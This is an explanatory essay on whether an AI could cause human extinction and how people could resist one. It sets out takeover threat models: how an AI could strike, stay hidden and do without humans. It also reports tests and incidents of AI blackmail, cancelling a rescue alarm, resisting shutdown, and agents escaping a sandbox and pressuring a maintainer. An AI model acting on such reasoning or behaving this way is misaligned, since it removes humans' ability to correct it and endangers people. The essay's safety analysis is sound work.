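Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the study and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. To test this, they looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate.

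### What RAND found

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of them. The explosions couldn't reach everybody, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The report found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction with these weapons, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

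The team was more worried about disease. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat, but in the report the team could not determine whether extinction by disease was likely and wrote only that they "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle for the AI is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so it would have to find and kill them some other way.

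Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis. However, the report finds it unclear what an AI would contribute, and the AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitoring.

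RAND therefore dismissed one route and left two open. It added that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population could die out in a later natural disaster. It also said that none of the three routes would lead to extinction unless somebody intended it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods people already know about. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, but it can't show that extinction is feasible, because nobody can assess a method that hasn't been described.

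### What the AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them. It would have to aim at extinction. It would need control of the physical systems that do the killing. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep running with no people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

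Precaution may only partly explain why an AI would aim to kill everyone. An AI that wants to be safe from people has a reason to keep attacking until they are harmless. According to RAND, extinction would require it to continue for much longer, hunting down scattered groups that could no longer threaten a data centre.

### Why killing most people is different from killing everyone

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of today's 8.2 billion people to leave only 5,000.

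The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people, while neighbouring American Samoa kept ships out and had no influenza deaths. About a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica, living for months on stored food. Such groups would last only if they could farm or fish once their stores ran out.

Some people might also be immune. In 1950 Australia released a virus that at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits that caught it. Within a decade milder strains had become common, and the surviving rabbits were passing on resistance. People breed far more slowly than rabbits, so they would have to rely mostly on resistance they already had.

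Even if 5,000 survivors found each other and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would need more than 500 years to reach a million. Small groups that never met might die out long before that. An AI that wanted everyone dead might only need to keep the survivors apart, but it would have to do so for generations.

### Which of the two precaution requires

An AI might only need to end the advanced chip industry to stop survivors from building the rival Soares describes. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor business disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again. The survivors of a general collapse, without reliable electricity or global trade, would presumably need much longer.

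This makes premise 5 easier to defend, because an AI could remove the threat without killing everyone, the harder task that RAND examined. But it weakens the conclusion, because the survivors of a collapse would pose no danger for generations and there would be far fewer of them to guard. Only an extremely patient AI, or one with some other motive, would have much reason to kill them too.

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks an AI could win with far less killing than that. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 people in the country. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

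RAND's study neglects this possibility, since most of the difficulties it describes come from people who are still free to hide and resist. But the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of the population to survive. People who knew the AI meant to kill them all would have no such reason to give up. An AI that had won this kind of control would also already be fairly safe from people, so it would have less reason to kill them as a precaution.

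### Heninger's argument that the AI would doom itself

Jeffrey Heninger discusses RAND's last requirement, that the AI can manage without people, in an essay for AI Impacts. He responds to Yudkowsky's claim that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger points out that both sides can lose a war, and that if everyone died tomorrow, the AI probably wouldn't survive either.

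People run the power stations, and they make and install replacement parts. Heninger estimates that the GPUs in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of what its engineers know isn't written down. They learned it from colleagues and by practice, and other companies have struggled to copy it.

Electricity would be the more urgent problem, because power stations and grids need attention long before most chips wear out. The RAND study likewise says that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

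A superintelligence might work out how to do all this work itself, but Heninger argues that it couldn't be sure without trying, and that an AI that killed everyone first would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because repairing a chip factory takes skills that most people with good hands lack.

One reader complained that Heninger overstated the difficulties because he hadn't tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. Some of them do have partial solutions. The AI could run a small fraction of the world's chips and keep the rest as spares, since nobody else would be using them. Rooftop solar panels can work for decades, so it could do without the grid if it scaled down enough. It would then have to build a new chip industry from salvaged materials and equipment before its robots wore out. That might be possible, but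 it would be strange to take such a risk as a precaution.

Heninger accepts that his argument applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future, but says that an AI without long-term goals would also have much less reason to seek power or kill everyone. Saklakov's model shows how patient the AI has to be for the argument to hold. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.99, and the AI can strike successfully at a cost of 1 but will break down six years later. Striking is then worth about 50, almost the same as cooperating with a 1% monthly risk of shutdown. An AI that cared less about the future might strike to avoid being switched off sooner, even though it would break down a few years later.

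### How soon robots could replace people

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defined this kind of independence in January 2026. She described a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She agrees with Heninger that AIs would need to reach this point before killing everyone. But she thinks they could plausibly reach it within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

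Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mainly their intelligence, which could improve quickly. Lee puts more weight on their bodies. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out would be a poor substitute. Lee's objection is more relevant to the precautionary argument, because a superintelligence would presumably have solved the problem of intelligence.

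Today's robots are a long way from running a supply chain. UBTech, a large Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 humanoid is 30–50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). Another humanoid, Figure 02, ran for 1,250 hours over about ten months at BMW (Techstrong, 2026, *Bodies Brains LINKED*), or roughly four hours a day. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Tesla's factories were not yet using its Optimus robot "in a material way" (Humanoid Guide, *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*).

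Larger orders have followed. In May 2026 a company called Humanoid signed a binding agreement with the German manufacturer Schaeffler. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid to deploy thousands of its humanoid robots on Schaeffler factory floors* (2026) says work will begin in German factories late in the year. Foxconn has been considering using humanoids at a new plant in Houston to help build AI servers, the computers that AIs run on, though IIoT World reports that it had not decided which model to use or how many.

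An AI would need enough robots as well as skilled ones. Techstrong cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 13,318 humanoids worldwide in 2025. If output doubled every year, they would have built about 10 million in total by 2034 and 100 million by 2037. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be about 900 times the 2025 rate. The robots would also need to be durable. If an AI needed 10 million robots and each lasted one year, it would have to build 10 million a year to maintain that number.

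Machines bolted to a factory floor matter as well as humanoids, since they already do a great deal of work. Lee expects these specialised machines to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or fixing it when it breaks. An AI that still needed people for the last 1% could not safely kill everyone.

Cotra also mentions that a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such machines might take decades to develop. If they were developed quickly, people would get very little warning from tracking the number of robots in factories.

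### Keeping some people at work

The AI might instead make people do what its robots can't. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by telling workers what to do through earpieces while watching through cameras on their heads. He expects that to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. The workers would need less training, because the AI would supply the knowledge.

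Lee thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of people, and they would have to be in the right places. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work. She guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people.

That dependence protects humanity from extinction much better than it protects most individuals. If the AI needed 40 million people, it could in principle do without 99.5% of the population. But it would have to spare the right people while killing almost everyone they knew, and then rely on them to maintain its power stations, which they could also switch off.

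Deceiving people looks easier than coercing them. Heninger doubts that an AI could persuade everyone with the necessary skills, because they are scattered across many countries and organisations, but most of them wouldn't need much persuading. They already build chips and run power stations for pay, and they would probably carry on if the customer were secretly an AI. This works only while the economy keeps running, so an AI that depends on these workers has a strong reason not to attack yet.

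### Striking early or late

An early strike can fail if the AI loses the war, or if it wins but then breaks down. If it is 90% likely to win but only 50% likely to survive without people afterwards, its overall chance of success is 45%. That is below the roughly 52% the AI needs in Saklakov's main example when the cost of striking is 1, but more than enough if people are 5% likely to shut it down in each step. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them less if it expects them to switch it off soon.

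Settling for a collapse wouldn't let the AI strike much earlier, because the industry that survivors would need to build a rival also supplies the AI with chips. Before destroying that industry, the AI would need a replacement that worked without people.

Heninger thinks people would notice the AI building one. It is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than to find out whether it is lying about its goals. But seeing this happen might not alarm anyone. Cotra expects companies to automate chip-making and power as fast as they can because it will be profitable, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology works. People would also buy and install robots themselves, and RAND warned in a separate 2025 paper that millions of these might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile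 AI.

The AI would also have trouble knowing when it could manage without people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are essential. To find out, the AI might have to run mines, factories and power stations for months without human help. This would be more suspicious than buying robots, although a company might well ask for the same test to reduce its wage bill.

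Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it still needs. If the number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, people would know that an AI had much less to lose by attacking them, perhaps early enough to do something about it.

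## RAND's studies of how humans could fight back

Even if people noticed in time that an AI was becoming independent, they would still need a way to stop it. After leading RAND's study of extinction, Michael Vermeer assessed three measures against a rogue AI in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

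He assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, is about to cause a catastrophe, and may be able to run without people to maintain it. He considers only measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that would have effects worldwide. He therefore leaves out bargaining, deterrence and simpler steps such as cutting the power to one data centre.

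### An electromagnetic pulse

The most destructive measure would be exploding nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can burn out the electronics connected to them. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. It could also bring down power grids, so an AI might lose its electricity even if its chips survived.

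One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, an area roughly the size of Iceland, would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the 48 contiguous American states at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

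Vermeer doubts that an electromagnetic pulse would work. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The only way to find out how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out street lights in Hawaii, but that is a poor guide to what would happen to modern computers indoors.

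The harm to people would be enormous. They would lose the electricity, communications and computers they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might recover from backups or keep using shielded robots. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like a first strike on them, and might retaliate.

### Shutting down the internet

The aim of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. But the internet has no single off switch because it consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which exchange information about what routes data can take. If the large companies that form its backbone all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes.

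The United States has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 central servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in America. If all the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once other computers' saved records expired. This would hinder people much more than an AI, which could use the numerical addresses directly.

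Governments could also disconnect the internet's cables. The internet has more than 1,000 exchanges, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private cables would still carry some, and an AI might need very little capacity to send instructions to copies of itself already in place.

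Payments, traffic control, emergency services and much of industry rely on the internet, so a long shutdown would do great harm. The shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove its copies, and they would have to coordinate this without the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work, though nobody has built the kinds he describes. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another kind, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would have to break into computers around the world, and the vermin would probably make many of them useless to their owners as well.

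The main difficulty is keeping control. To win, a hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as the AI it was hunting, and people might then have two rogue AIs. Digital vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. People could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. The hunter would lose this important advantage if the rogue AI were already running the data centres, as Agent-5 is in *AI 2027*.

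Vermeer suggests combining the measures, with the pulse as a last resort, but he doubts that even this would be enough. If he is right, an AI that has already spread has little reason to kill people to prevent a pulse or an internet shutdown. Hunter/killer AI is a more serious threat to it, much like the rival in Soares's argument, but here too the AI could take people's data centres instead of killing anyone.

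### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also studied how officials might react to a rogue AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which they ran four times with different players, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. For two hours, the players acted as senior members of the National Security Council and advised the President.

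The crisis begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows what they want.

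In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

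The players did find some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible. The government could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

But the players thought the government had little ability to shut down machines on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would need help from the companies that made them, including foreign ones. Some players wanted robots to have physical off switches, in case an AI had taken over the software. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

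Four two-hour games can't show how long real officials would take to identify a rogue AI, especially as the organisers told the players halfway through that an AI was responsible. But the players' disagreement suggests that if an AI could make its attack look like China's, the two countries best able to stop it might fight each other instead. The AIs in Veld's scenario try to start a war for much the same reason.

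### Why resistance may come late

The exercise starts with an attack that nobody could miss, but a more careful AI would give people much less evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a warning scale based largely on incidents involving AIs in everyday use. Level 2 includes isolated incidents, level 4 includes widespread ones and evidence that an AI is strategically hiding something, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale should help people notice a clumsy AI, but an AI planning a treacherous turn would try not to cause any incidents, so people might see nothing unusual until level 5.

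Once governments suspected an AI, they would have to agree on what to do. Players in all four runs wanted international cooperation, including with China, but expected it to be very hard to arrange in time. A country that switched off its own data centres would lose their services at once, while the AI could carry on in other countries. Each government would therefore have a reason to wait for the others.

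Waiting could put humans at a serious disadvantage. A week passes between the two halves of the exercise, and in that time an AI that doubled its number of copies every day would end up with 128 times as many.

People also depend on the systems they would have to switch off, and will depend on them more as AI does more work. The players asked how much economic and social harm their emergency measures would do. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10,000 people, because hospitals and food deliveries would fail, but prevent an attack that would kill 100 million. If only the number of deaths mattered, the shutdown would be worth ordering whenever the chance of an attack was above 1 in 10,000. Few officials would order it on such a small chance, because the 10,000 deaths would be certain and people would blame them for those deaths.

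### Many AIs of merely human ability

An AI might not need to be a superintelligence to overcome this kind of resistance. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could win because there would be so many of them. He leaves aside why they would want to, and assumes that AIs around the world cooperate against people.

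In his example, training an AI that can do any work a person could do remotely takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing power to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. That is around 6% of the world's five billion people of working age, and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

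The number of copies depends heavily on how much more computing power it takes to train an AI than to run it. If running each copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be only about 30 million. Karnofsky chose his figures for an AI that arrives around 2036, and he says the central estimates in the report he used would give even more copies. Even 300 million is a thousand times the number of Agent-4 copies in *AI 2027*.

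People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, since most servers might be in a few places. He therefore expects the AIs to behave well until they have a safe "headquarters". Human allies might rent land and servers for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for it. From there they could make money, build robots and weapons, and recruit more allies, until governments hesitated to attack them.

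This makes premise 5 more plausible, because the AIs don't have to invent anything beyond human ability. But Karnofsky makes a strong assumption that they all cooperate, and hundreds of millions of plotters would struggle to keep a secret. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of being caught, people would catch about 300 a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents but doubts they would make the whole world stop using AI. He compares the AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and rise up quickly once they see a chance to win.

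### What people have in their favour

People probably have the best chance of stopping an AI early, while it still depends on a few large data centres. These buildings are hard to hide, and people can cut off their electricity from outside. Vermeer left such local measures out of his study, but he thinks they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if people knew where the AI was. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI would try to copy itself to others. Governments might have to act in several places at once, though this would still be much easier than shutting down the internet.

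An AI might also try something too early and fail. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused its model training.

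The agents were trying to get a better score, which is far from trying to take over the world. But the incident is good evidence that a failure can alarm people quickly. Two days later, two members of Congress proposed a law on shutting down AIs. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cited a poll taken after this and other incidents that summer. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

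Warnings like this are limited because the AIs that people catch will tend to be the worst at hiding, and a more capable AI could read about their mistakes. An alarmed public is also more likely to switch AIs off, which in Saklakov's model can provoke an AI to attack earlier, though the attack is then more likely to fail.

People can also make their infrastructure harder to attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be limited by physics, computation and information theory. For example, if someone encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message and never reuses the key, no amount of intelligence can recover the message without it. An AI could still trick someone into handing over the key, so the people who run such systems need protection too.

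An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that defences that could stop a superintelligence would also work against a person who used an obedient AI to seize power. Like Buterin's air filters, these defences wouldn't directly threaten an AI. But they could make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because a country that could manage without the internet for a month would be more willing to turn the internet off.

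### What people had organised by late 2026

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) complains that research focuses almost entirely on preventing a loss of control and neglects how to respond to one. He distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. If it were impossible, an emergency response would come too late, so governments would have to invest in resilience beforehand.

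Most of the plans people proposed in 2026 were about slowing AI down. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the escape, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees wanted the American government to help develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they didn't call for an immediate one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI down (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

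Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. He also wants a speed limit to stop AIs from improving themselves without enough human involvement, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

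Anthropic has started working with such evaluators and has delayed training a new model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Terry (2026) found in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside the company.

These proposals might help people discover a misaligned AI before it could escape, and give them more time to prepare. They would do much less against an AI that had already spread. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, much like the back channel that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted. Even after an AI had spread, the hotline could help the two governments avoid blaming each other for the AI's attack, provided each believed what the other told it.

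Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that already mention loss of control. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure, is more directly about emergencies. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful AIs would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down.

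*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", defined as an AI carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Klaassen and Frazier think that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who should use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A developer can shut down only the copies it controls, so an AI that had copied itself to stolen or secretly rented servers would keep running there.

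Congress had not passed the bill by 26 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress began in January.

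## Tests of present AI models facing shutdown or conflict

A kill switch is of little use if the AI can stop people from pressing it. Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can put today's models in situations where someone is about to shut them down or attack them, and count how often the models fight back. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether an AI would resist shutdown or strike first.

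### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead (Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*).

A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, and beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints its main points. Each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and permission to send emails on its own. In some runs the company planned to replace the model with a newer one, and in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer sometimes acted maliciously when that was the only way to avoid replacement or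 achieve their goals.

Anthropic ran its main blackmail test 100 times on each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

In a more extreme version, the executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him unless help arrives. An alarm will automatically call the emergency services unless the model cancels it, and the model's instructions allow it to cancel only false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alarm in at least some runs.

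Of the tests here, this one comes closest to killing as a precaution, since the model lets a man die who is about to replace it. But because the threat is imminent, this is a pre-emptive strike rather than a preventive one. Anthropic drew the same distinction in a passage reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic's blackmail tests gave models a chance to forestall an imminent act. It suggested that a model might also harm someone who "poses a not-yet-imminent threat", but its study did not explore that case.

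The main objection to the study is that its scenarios are contrived. The model happens to find a secret about the person it needs to influence, and Anthropic deliberately left it few other options. The results are weak evidence about premise 6, that killing takes fewer resources or is more certain to work than the alternatives, because the models had hardly any alternatives to compare.

A model might also blackmail people only because it recognises a test and plays along. Anthropic checked this by having Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This is evidence against it just playing along, although a model's stated belief about its situation may not drive its behaviour. It may still have been following a familiar plot from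 fiction in its training data.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic ran new simulations on more recent models from six developers, again looking deliberately for harmful behaviour. By then it could also cite a case from real use, whereas in June 2025 it had known of none. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, had rejected some code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The maintainer had obstructed the agent's work but wasn't trying to shut it down.

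### Palisade's shutdown tests

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested shutdown more directly. They gave models a series of simple maths problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the researchers told the model partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

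In an early version of the study from 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100. The full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models rarely or never interfered, but with certain prompt wordings one model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

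Critics think the models were confused rather than trying to survive. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. The models they tried then stopped resisting.

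Palisade found that clearer instructions often helped, but not with every model. It also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user. Neither a wish to survive nor simple confusion obviously explains this difference.

Whether a model "wants" to survive matters less than whether it keeps resisting shutdown after people have made clear that they want it to stop. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some maths problems could be acting like Omohundro's chess robot, which needs no survival instinct to resist. If the model gives way once people have made their wishes clear, it was following the instruction it took to be more important, and its goals do not conflict with people's in the way premise 2 requires.

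By that standard, most of the results are reassuring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests that most of the findings for 12 of the 13 models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. The remaining cases are harder to dismiss, because a model that ignores a clear instruction about shutdown is a problem whatever the reason. But shutdown would only have kept these models from doing a few more maths problems, so the tests provide little evidence about how an AI would respond to being shut down partway through a project lasting many years.

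### Simulated nuclear crises

The maths problems also included no opponent for the models to attack. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a side's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

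At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

One scenario, called First Strike Fear, sets up the mutual fear in Schelling's story of the burglar. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2, the only time any model chose it deliberately. Claude played the same scenario against Gemini, wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and chose to de-escalate. Two games are far too few to show how often models would respond in either way.

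Payne also looked for the logic of preventive war in the games where a rising power faced a declining one, and in all of them he found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. Goldstein expects the same reasoning from people who are losing ground to AI. However, the scenario given to the rising power included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited this as a reason to be bold. The games show that models can follow the logic of a preventive strike when given its premise, but not that a model would come to fear a shifting balance on its own.

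The most striking result is that GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost all four games that it played against other models. When it knew which turn would be the last, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Saklakov's model similarly implies that an AI has more reason to attack if it expects to be stopped soon. But the deadlines in Payne's games came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Even with a deadline, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because the program turned a lesser attack into a larger one by accident.

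Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The models played roles, including that of a risk-taking leader, and tried to win a game in which nobody could die. Payne didn't include human players, who might also have escalated. But he cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China.

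The larger problem for the precautionary argument is that the models were playing human leaders who feared other human leaders, not defending themselves. A model that plays a reckless president might behave quite differently when it is threatened itself, and we can't tell from the games whether it would be more or less reckless.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The test was not meant to examine how models treat people. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

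AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that models took against real people or organisations outside the challenge, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic still regards the behaviour as severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

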